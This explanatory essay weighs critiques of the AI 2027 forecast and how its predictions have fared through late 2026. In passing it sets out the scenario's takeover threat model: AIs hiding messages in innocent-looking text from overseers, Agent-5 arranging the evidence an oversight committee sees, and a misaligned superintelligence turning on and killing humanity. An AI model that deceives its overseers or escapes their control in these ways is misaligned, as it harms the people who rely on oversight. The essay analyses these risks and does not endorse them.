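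A separate takeoff supplement covered the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. It estimated how long the remaining research would take without AI's help, then shortened that time as AI sped up the work. Steve Newman, a critic, noted that the supplement compressed about a hundred years of research into roughly one. He objected that for that to happen, every part of the research would have to speed up by about that much. If 5% of the hundred years' work went no faster, that part alone would take five years.

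The *AI 2027* team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that an AI better than every human researcher could speed up every task those researchers do, leaving computing power for experiments as the main limit. He thought better-chosen experiments could get more than a hundred times as much out of the same computers. His reply answers Newman's general point, but it relies on an estimate that nobody could check in 2025, because it concerned AIs far more capable than any that existed.

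### Did the growth curve decide the answer?

titotal, who is a computational physicist, examined the code behind the timeline forecast and concluded that one assumption did much of the work. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that time horizons would grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. These times add up to 45 months however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028.

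The table uses the forecasters' central values and leaves out AI's help with research and the adjustment for speed and cost.

| Time horizon needed, starting from 15 minutes | Doublings | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 10,000 years of work | 26 | 118 months | 42 months |

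On the accelerating curve, making the goal a thousand times harder than Lifland's adds only five months to the forecast. The starting point matters just as little. Another critic, Peter Johnson, complained that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus".

titotal also showed that two curves could fit METR's eleven data points about equally well and then diverge completely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. The data could not show which was right, so the choice depended on the forecasters' judgement.

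Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a widely shared graph that did not represent the model's typical output. They still thought progress could plausibly accelerate, because someone who can do a month-long task probably needs few new skills for a two-month one. The *AI 2027* team admitted that its version of the curve was "quick-and-dirty", but it relied more on the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which depends much less on the curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that without this acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely but would still have more than a 10% chance.

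titotal's criticism is strong against the time-horizon model, because the central result barely responds to quantities that ought to matter. It doesn't show that 2027 was an unreasonable guess. The benchmarks-and-gaps model avoids much of the problem, but only by relying on direct guesses about how long each gap will take to cross.

Other corrections moved the dates later. In May 2025, Lifland revised both models, mostly to better account for research getting harder as it advances. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in his time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in his benchmarks-and-gaps model. The most likely year in the second model hardly changed, with 2027 and 2028 now about equally likely. In December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The error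 had made the median about nine months too early.

### The rebuilt model

That month the team replaced both methods with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It simulates AI taking over coding, then learning to choose good research directions, and finally improving itself without human help. Its median for fully automated coding was roughly three to five years later than the old models'. Most of the change came from correcting the original reasoning about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, which had been too optimistic. Less of it came from new evidence about AI in the eight months after publication.

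The new model also gives a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence, the second half of the story, within a year. Lifland's own estimate was 30%, and he gave a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. In the race ending of AI 2027, the transition takes about nine months. So even if step 7 had happened on time, he would have thought it more likely than not that the rest would go more slowly than in the story.

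The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the new model's inputs are still guesses. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters and found that the one for accelerating time horizons could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. So titotal's complaint about the curve also applies to the new model.

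Kwa built an alternative model with eight parameters and no accelerating time horizon. Its median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research was in 2032, so a forecast of the early 2030s does not depend on the disputed curve. Kwa's parameters are also educated guesses, and he spent only about 15 hours on the model. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) places a similar condition on the AI 2027 authors' own forecasts, which assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

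## Does AI 2027 need too many improbable things to happen together?

An AI 2027 co-author wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *My AI predictions for 2027* that the scenario had been roughly their "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction". That means they gave AI about a 20% chance of moving at least as fast as in the story, so a critic who calls the scenario unlikely to happen on time is not disagreeing with them. Marcus made the much stronger claim that the race ending had practically no chance of coming true within ten years, and he supported it with a calculation.

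### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus liked that AI 2027 aimed to get people to act on AI risk, and he agreed that the world was unprepared. But he objected that it used storytelling where it should have used forecasting. It reminded him of the Linda problem, because people love vivid scenarios but are bad at judging their probability.

Marcus accepted the prediction that agents would be clumsy in mid-2025. His doubts began with Agent-1, which AI 2027 describes as "great" at helping with AI research by the end of that year. To build it, companies would have had to stop their agents from making silly mistakes within about six months. Marcus thought this unlikely because the AI field has a long record of missed promises. In 2012 people heard that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, but in 2025 about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities had them.

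Everything later in the story depends on Agent-1, and Marcus found the later systems even less plausible because the story barely explains how anyone builds them. Agent-2 learns from synthetic data, which is training material that AI generates. This works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an invented answer about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go. Agent-3 follows within about three months, although OpenAI had already spent more than two years on GPT-5. After that, the AIs have to acquire drives of their own and turn on people, politicians have to make a particular series of choices, and humanity has to lose without much of a fight.

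"Generously, perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", Marcus gave each of these longshots a 1 in 20 chance. He supposed that there were eight and, for simplicity, that they were independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 4 in 100 billion

He concluded that the chance of AI replacing us with domesticated human-like animals in the next decade was "indistinguishable from zero", and that an asteroid was much more likely to hit him.

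The multiplication is correct, but the result applies to the ending only if the longshots are independent, 5% is a reasonable estimate for each, the ending needs all eight, and a longshot that happens late has the same effect on the ending as one that never happens.

### What if the longshots are connected?

If we know only that each of eight events has a 5% chance, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 5% (the Fréchet limits). Marcus's figure is very near the bottom of that range.

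Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI research turns out to be easy to automate and that companies and governments race to do it. If both happen, each of the eight longshots has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a chance of about half a percent, so its overall chance is still 5%. The joint probability is then 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or about 2%, which is 550 million times what it would be if the longshots were independent.

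We don't know whether such a strong common cause exists. If the favourable world has a 10% chance but each longshot has only a 30% chance in it, the joint probability is about 1 in 150,000. That is very low, but more than 100,000 times higher than 4 in 100 billion. Marcus's number is so small that even a slight doubt about independence greatly raises the estimate. If there is a 1% chance that the strong common cause exists, and the joint probability is 2% when it does, that possibility alone contributes 0.02%, about five million times his total.

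The improbable technical steps are certainly connected. An AI with Agent-5's abilities can do whatever Agents 1 to 4 could do, so a 5% estimate that Agent-5 will exist by some date already accounts for the difficulty of reaching the earlier levels. Treating the five agents as independent events, each with a 5% chance, would turn that 5% into 1 in 3.2 million.

The *AI 2027* team noticed a similar pattern when they invited sceptics to bet against them. They report that most of the offers came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, so the sceptics' doubts seem to have been largely about that one question. To avoid betting on it repeatedly, the team asked for bets on what would happen *if* there was an intelligence explosion.

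The link between the technical longshots and the others is less clear. Rushed development could bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe, which would make an early superintelligence more likely to be misaligned. But when an AI arrives is, by itself, weak evidence about what goals it will have.

Marcus could avoid the problem by saying that each longshot has a 5% chance *given that all the earlier ones have happened*. The chain rule would then give his answer without assuming independence. But those figures are harder to defend. He would have to say, for example, that if a company already had an AI better than any human at AI research, there would be only a 5% chance of it leading to something much better, and that if a hostile superintelligence were already running the economy and advising the army, humanity would still have a 95% chance of surviving. Someone might have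 good reasons for one of these figures, but Marcus would need good reasons for all eight to defend his total.

### Is 5% generous?

The table shows what other figures would give, if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Probability of each of eight steps | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 18% | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 56% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
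| 90% | 43% |

So a person who gives each step a 50% chance should give the whole chain less than half a percent. This is the strongest form of the improbability argument, and it doesn't require any single step to be very unlikely.

The result depends as much on the number of steps as on the probability given to each. Marcus never lists his eight steps. Four steps at 5% each would have given about 6 in a million, 160,000 times the probability for eight. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, makes a similar complaint with a shorter list. It describes most scenes as sober extrapolations from the scene before, but says the story inserts science-fiction technology "at 3 or 4 places". If each insertion has an even chance, given the ones before it, the chain has a probability of about 13% with three insertions or 6% with four.

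The same commentary gives an example of a step that depends on another, unstated step. By early 2026 in the story, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. The author thought this possible, but only with an "additional lucky cause", since the company would also have to reorganise its work around the new tools better than anyone else in the industry, while hiring rapidly. Other apparent steps can be dropped from the list. The author asked why OpenBrain's dominance should be inevitable, but a reader pointed out that OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads, so the scenario doesn't require one particular company to win.

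Marcus's best evidence for low probabilities is that past forecasts have often missed their dates. This is a good reason to expect delays but weaker evidence that something will never happen. Driverless cars were years late, but by his own count they had reached ten cities. There is no comparable history of AIs acquiring goals, or of committees deciding whether to switch off a superhuman AI, so any probability for those steps, whether 5% or 50%, is a guess.

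### What the ending needs

Marcus's essay questions the ten things below, among others. The right-hand column asks whether the race ending could still happen without them.

| Longshot | What the race ending needs |
|---|---|
| Agents that are great at AI research by the end of 2025 | Such agents at some point |
| Synthetic data for subjects where nobody can check the answers | Some way for AI to learn those subjects |
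| "Neuralese", AI reasoning in strings of numbers | Something that keeps people from confirming that the AI is misaligned |
| AI far beyond human genius in every field | AI capable enough to defeat humanity |
| AI with drives of its own | Behaviour that amounts to having goals |
| AI that turns on people | The same |
| A specific set of political choices | Nobody stops the AI in time |
| Humans who go down without a fight | Humans who lose |
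| Car factories quickly converted to make robots | Some way to keep datacentres and power stations running without people |
| Domesticated human-like animals | Nothing of the kind |

In most rows, the ending needs something broader than the longshot that Marcus doubted. For example, it needs AIs whose reasoning people can't read, and *AI 2027* names two ways this could happen without neuralese. Companies might train AIs to think in an efficient artificial language that people can't follow. They might also train the AIs' English reasoning to look nice, and the AIs could learn to hide messages in innocent-looking text. If neuralese has a 30% chance, and one of the substitutes has a 40% chance when neuralese doesn't appear, the chance of unreadable reasoning is 30% + 70% × 40%, or 58%. A critic who multiplies by 30% instead makes the ending look about half as likely as it should.

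The plot also needs less persuasion than the story depicts. Agent-5 charms officials and wins every argument, but the race ending of AI 2027 includes a note that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many people already want to believe the AI is safe, and Agent-5 supplies them with arguments.

The objection that the scenario needs unlikely political decisions is harder to dismiss, because the race ending gives people several more chances to stop after the 6–4 vote. In November 2027 China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and the president refuses, although most of the American public favours negotiating. OpenBrain then gives Agent-5 more autonomy. In December the AI still avoids an open coup because people could probably shut it down. In 2028 the army reluctantly takes humans out of the loop.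 If people have an 80% chance of carrying on at each of these five points, including the vote, given that they carried on before, the chance that they never stop is 33%.

These decisions also affect one another, mostly in ways that make the ending more likely. By November the committee has decided that things are probably fine, nothing has visibly gone wrong, and Agent-5 is arranging the evidence the committee sees. Each decision to continue makes the next one easier, while a public scandal or a failed sabotage attempt would make it harder. The 6–4 vote therefore matters more than the later decisions.

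The scenario's probability also depends on how its ending is defined. *Most Questionable Details* points out that instead of launching the biological attack, the AI could have destroyed the nuclear submarines, talked people into leaving the most valuable land, and ignored them once they were harmless. Most people would still be alive, but humanity would have lost control of its future, as in Carlsmith's definition of catastrophe.

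After this pruning, four broad conditions remain: someone builds AI capable enough to defeat humanity, its goals lead it to turn on people, nobody stops it in time, and it kills nearly everyone and keeps operating without them. Their joint probability could still be very low, but a critic has to argue for that directly.

### Late is not the same as never

Marcus writes that if a longshot fails to arrive on time, "the entire timeline is moved back". A few lines later, he says the whole scenario fails if any step doesn't happen. His multiplication treats every delay as a failure of the whole scenario. He then uses the result to argue against the outcome happening "in the next decade", although the scenario's dates put that outcome several years before the decade ends.

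His doubts about Agent-1 show how large the difference is. Suppose an advance has a 5% chance of arriving in the next six months, and the same chance in each later six-month period if it hasn't arrived yet. Its chance of arriving within ten years is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Now suppose the same is true of all eight longshots. If each can begin only after the previous one has happened, the chance of completing the chain in ten years is about 1 in 81,000, which is still more than 300,000 times Marcus's figure. If people can work on all eight at once, the chance is 0.64⁸, or about 3%. Both calculations leave out any common cause. They also assume that every longshot gets repeated chances to happen, which is reasonable for an invention but not for a fact about an AI's goals.

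Marcus would not promise that AGI was more than ten years away. If he gave AGI within ten years even a 10% chance, the steps after it would need a joint probability of about 1 in 2.6 billion to bring the total down to his figure. His case against the outcome therefore depends on what AIs would want and what people would do, and he says much less about these than about the technology. He thinks it possible but "far from certain" that AIs would choose to enslave us, which could mean a probability of 5% or 50%, and he cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers it deeply unlikely.

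Some critics doubt the scenario's dates without dismissing its dangers. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a post on the New England Skeptical Society's website, calls the scenario unlikely but its basic elements "all individually plausible". Both can be true, because a long chain of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. The post then suggests adding 20 years to the dates and asks whether that makes readers feel much better.

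The extra years should be a little reassuring, since they would give people time to prepare. The authors also didn't think superintelligence was certain to arrive in that time. Harms wrote in his essay for MIRI that nobody associated with AI 2027 was more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years, and he guessed that most of the authors were well below 90% for superintelligence by 2045.

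### When progress works against the story

Connections between steps can also make a scenario *less* likely than multiplying the steps' probabilities suggests. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave a good example in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He set aside the scenario's dates and the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default, and criticised the ending, in which AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He argued that the story gives the leading AI godlike powers but barely improves everyone else's defences, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

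If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he reasoned, the second strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in buildings. Better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would reach fewer than one and die out. Constant environmental testing would also make it hard for a biological weapon to spread unnoticed.

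The chain rule multiplies the chance that AI can launch such an attack by the chance that the defences in place at that point would fail, not the chance that today's defences would. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of acquiring the weapons, and today's defences would fail against them 80% of the time. Multiplying these gives 40%. But if the progress that produces the weapons also improves the defences, so that they fail only 30% of the time, the right answer is 15%.

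Buterin's defence is also a conjunctive claim, with three conditions. Local authorities that the dominant AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. If each condition has a 60% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 22%. Buterin thinks the second and third are much more achievable than pessimists assume. AI that finds software bugs should eventually help developers more than attackers, since developers can fix the bugs before release, and a personal AI loyal to its user could help the user resist manipulation. He also argues that the defences don't have to work perfectly, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position.

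Replying on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) asked who would build the defences. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal AIs to protect people. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that the best AIs are all in one coalition by then, and could fail to build any defence that would get in their way, or build it badly. He also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any people can name, so showing that one weapon might fail proves little.

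If one group of AIs designs and runs the filters, sensors and vaccines, these seemingly separate safeguards can all fail together, like reactor pumps that share a power supply.

Others in the discussion were less sure that the AIs could get away with it. Tom Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their fifty best ideas for defence and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what the omission meant. He compared them to members of the public who want OpenAI to limit its own power but can't agree on whether its failure to do more is sinister.

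Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far ahead the misaligned AIs would need to be. Kokotajlo thought a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, because rolling out the physical infrastructure could take years. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the lead, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the alignment work to delay that company by more than three months.

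Their replies work well for the story as written. If every powerful AI is misaligned and on the same side, there is nobody to build Buterin's defences. But the ending then depends on there being no strong, friendly AI outside the coalition, a condition that is easy to miss. Adding it makes the final attack more likely to succeed but the scenario less likely to get that far. Kokotajlo also accepted that real events would probably be messier than a single clean strike, and that longer timelines leave more room for defence. A delay of several years could therefore make the outcome less likely as well as later.

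Money and politics could also slow AI progress. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that this progress tends to slow itself. As AI gets more useful, companies spend more of their computing power on serving customers and less on research, start-ups turn into cautious corporations, and the public gets angry. The *AI 2027* team agreed that these effects were real and important. But they expected the intelligence explosion to take only about a year, mostly out of public view, and thought private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. They cited Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $30 billion that had never released a product. Their reply is convincing if the explosion is that fast, but if it takes five years, the effects Leicht describes have time to slow it.

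### A superhuman coder is not enough

Marcus thought the team's timeline supplement made a decent case that a superhuman coder *could* arrive in 2027. He complained that readers might mistake this for evidence about the whole scenario, when it concerns only one of many things the ending requires. He was right, because even a good forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive doesn't show whether AI will be misaligned or whether people will hand it power.

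Knowing when a superhuman coder will arrive may not even let us predict when the next technical step will come. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* accepts that a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035, but doubts that it would speed up AI research very much. Companies already have more ideas than they can test, because experiments need huge amounts of computing power and some take weeks. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of its coder and 25% for experiments. The reviewer would rather run about 33,000 copies and have a fifth more computing power for experiments. The review estimates that superhuman coders would make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, compared with five times as fast in AI 2027's takeoff supplement.

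The reviewer also questioned whether OpenBrain could afford so much research, because its revenue in the story grows much faster than OpenAI expected its own to grow. Less revenue would mean less computing power for research, slower progress, and then even less revenue, so a shortfall would make all the steps less likely together. This looks like less of a problem now that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected.

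Marcus also made a fair request for numbers when he wrote that a serious analysis would have tried to give each longshot a probability. The team did this in detail for the technical steps. For the AI's motives, it published only rough guesses, in Kokotajlo's supplement on goals. For example, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 25%, 5% and 40%, respectively, as the chance that the goals in the company's written specification would feature prominently. None of the supplement's guesses is the chance that the AI turns on people. AI 2027 gives no probabilities for the committee's vote, the rejected treaty or the army's decision to trust Agent-5. Readers can't check the team's joint probability for the race ending, because the team didn't publish the numbers needed to calculate it.

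### The answer for each reading

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. They are probabilities that three imaginary readers might have assigned in April 2025, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Doubtful reader | Undecided reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capable of defeating humanity exists by the end of 2027 | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| *Or*: it exists early enough for the ending to happen by 2035 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
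| Its goals lead it to turn on people | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| It kills nearly everyone | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The worried reader's 20% for 2027 matches the estimate of the AI 2027 author who put the story at the 80th percentile for speed. For simplicity, the last three conditions have the same probability at either date, although people would probably be better prepared for a later arrival.

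The exact story also needs many details. Suppose it needs only four: the theft of the weights around February 2027 (10%), a leak followed by a committee vote (5%), a sham peace between the American and Chinese AIs (10%) and a biological attack in mid-2030 (10%). The probability of all four is 1 in 20,000. To get the probability of the outcome by any route, the three readers add 0.1%, 2% and 4%, respectively, for other ways AI could kill nearly everyone by 2035, such as a person ordering it to.

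| Reading | Doubtful reader | Undecided reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact story | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 220,000 |
| Core chain on the story's dates | 0.003% | 0.4% | 9% |
| Core chain by 2035 | 0.06% | 3% | 36% |
| Outcome by 2035, by any route | 0.2% | 5% | 40% |

The objection is correct if it means that the exact story won't happen, and even readers worried about AI risk agree. But that is a weak criticism, because the *AI 2027* team expected to get details wrong. They wrote that they were "not particularly attached to this particular scenario" and had explored many other branches.

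The objection that the race ending won't happen *on time* is strong. All three readers give the core chain less than a 10% chance of happening on the story's dates, even without Marcus's 5% figures.

Marcus's conclusion that the ending has practically no chance within a decade does not follow from his calculation. Even the doubtful reader, who gives the AI only a 10% chance of existing in time and a 10% chance of turning on people if it does, puts the core chain at about 1 in 1,700, which is about 15 million times Marcus's figure. A critic defending a probability near zero would have to show that at least one of the four conditions is almost impossible given the others, or that several are very unlikely given the earlier ones. Marcus's evidence about missed deadlines mainly concerns the first condition. The doubtful and worried readers disagree more about what happens if such an AI arrives,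 where they differ by a factor of about 75, than about whether it arrives by 2035, where they differ by a factor of 8.

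## How have the steps of AI 2027 fared since April 2025?

By December 2026, only the early steps of AI 2027 had reached their predicted dates. They concern clumsy agents, huge datacentres, AI that speeds up research, and a Chinese national project. The steps that the ending depends on are all set in 2027 or later, so the assessments so far mostly measure whether the technology is on schedule.

### What the graders found

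*Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that progress at the end of September 2025 was about one month behind the scenario. It also noted that the mid-2025 predictions were the easiest to verify.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that, across 15 numerical predictions, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. The project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the project had predicted.

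The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors got the lower figure by averaging by category, which they did because they were less sure what a given amount of computing power would achieve than how much of it companies would have.

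The lowest-scoring category, at 17%, was how much AI speeds up AI research. An article on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important prediction, since the rest of the scenario depends on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the score was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. For example, if they had expected the speed-up to grow from 15% to 30%, but now think it grew from 3% to 18%, it would have grown by the full 15 points they predicted. Measured from the old starting point, it would have grown by only 3 points, a fifth of the prediction.

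They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. They admitted that some of these were easy, since AI companies already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the story came out, for example. One prediction was clearly wrong. In the story, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but they estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

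In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to 70–90% of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a working figure. Some of that rise may come from a change in what the team counted, because it dropped the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 computing predictions. It also left out the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data. The biggest numerical error was still in the prediction about public concern over AI, which had hardly moved in the poll the team had chosen. As far as the team knew, China had not merged its AI projects into one, but its best models were about seven months behind America's, close to the six months in the story.

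An independent tracker of 53 predictions had a more favourable-looking count in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27, or 51%. One person with no connection to the authors runs the tracker, using AI agents to collect evidence and approving each change by hand. The count gives equal weight to predictions about test scores and government decisions, and "on track" includes things that have not happened yet, so 51% is neither a probability nor a measure of speed. Most capability predictions were late, while several about security and politics were early, a pattern the averages hide.

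The same pattern appears in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In the scenario, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws by itself, and that this ability had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027.

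Other parallels are looser. In AI 2027, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside the project in May 2027. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. Anyone who searches a long story for resemblances will find some, and FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure how many details were right. It was also not a complete outsider, since its forecasters had contributed to the original timeline supplement. Despite the parallels, it moved its own date for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

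### The authors' changing dates

During 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later, mostly because they corrected their models. In 2026 they moved them earlier. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
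| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the April change. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than the three forecasters had thought, and Kokotajlo now estimated that it doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered the task length he thought AI would have to reach to count as an automated coder, from three years of work to one.

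In August they added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that coding was going twice as fast as it would without AI, and that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast. The speed added by AI therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without it, which takes a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. In his full model the doublings get faster, so the date is earlier.

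Three methods, based on task length, coding speed and revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. But he supplied the guesses for all three, so they probably share errors. The team said it tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, though it could not rule out unconscious bias.

The ranges in the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

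By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had changed their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

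### METR's finding at Anthropic

The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

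Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the 1.9 estimate, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of 0.9).

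Lifland and colleagues put that 1.7 five months ahead of AI 2027, although the story has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The 1.7 measures overall AI progress, which comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, while the 1.9 covers only algorithms. So far, AI mostly speeds up work on algorithms. Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. On the same assumptions, an overall figure of 1.7 requires them to improve about 2 to 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the story's 1.9.

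Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, then roughly estimated that the researchers themselves must be working ten times as fast. She took into account that they need computing power to test their ideas, that AI doesn't supply more of it, and that new ideas get harder to find. Her estimate is close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

The authors' own models had not predicted this. In August the most aggressive of them gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The team looked for the fault in its model but reached no firm conclusion. Some others were less surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

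Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR acknowledged that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz accepted that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 than 2. If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller gain, it would be speeding up algorithmic progress by less than 50%, so Anthropic would not yet have reached the speedup that AI 2027 forecast for early 2026.

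In its October safety report for a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own. According to Decrypt, the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The lab attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in its organisation. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

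The October finding deserves more weight than the interview, because it came with measurements and the head of an AI company has reasons to sound impressive. The finding doesn't contradict METR's estimate, since one lab may be ahead of another, and AI 2027 needs only one company to automate its research. But it gives good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its speed. The AI 2027 team's new forecasts used several methods, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most relied on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. If those are too high, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

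### What happened to Marcus's longshots

These are the longshots that Marcus discussed most fully:

| Longshot | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents that are great at AI research by the end of 2025 | Missed the date, but probably true at Anthropic by October 2026 |
| Agents that no longer make silly mistakes | Better, but not solved |
| "Online learning", an AI that never stops training | Due in January 2027 |
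| Synthetic data for subjects where nobody can check the answers | Unclear |
| Neuralese | Due in March 2027, with no leading model known to use it |
| AI with drives of its own | Disputed |
| The story's political choices | Mostly due in 2027 or later, with China's national project already late |
| Car factories converted to make robots, and humans who lose without a fight | Not due |

Marcus was right about the first date. The AI Futures Project itself said that at the end of 2025, AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. A METR trial had found that tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. But Marcus also expected such agents to stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. If METR is right about Anthropic, the agents were less than a year late.

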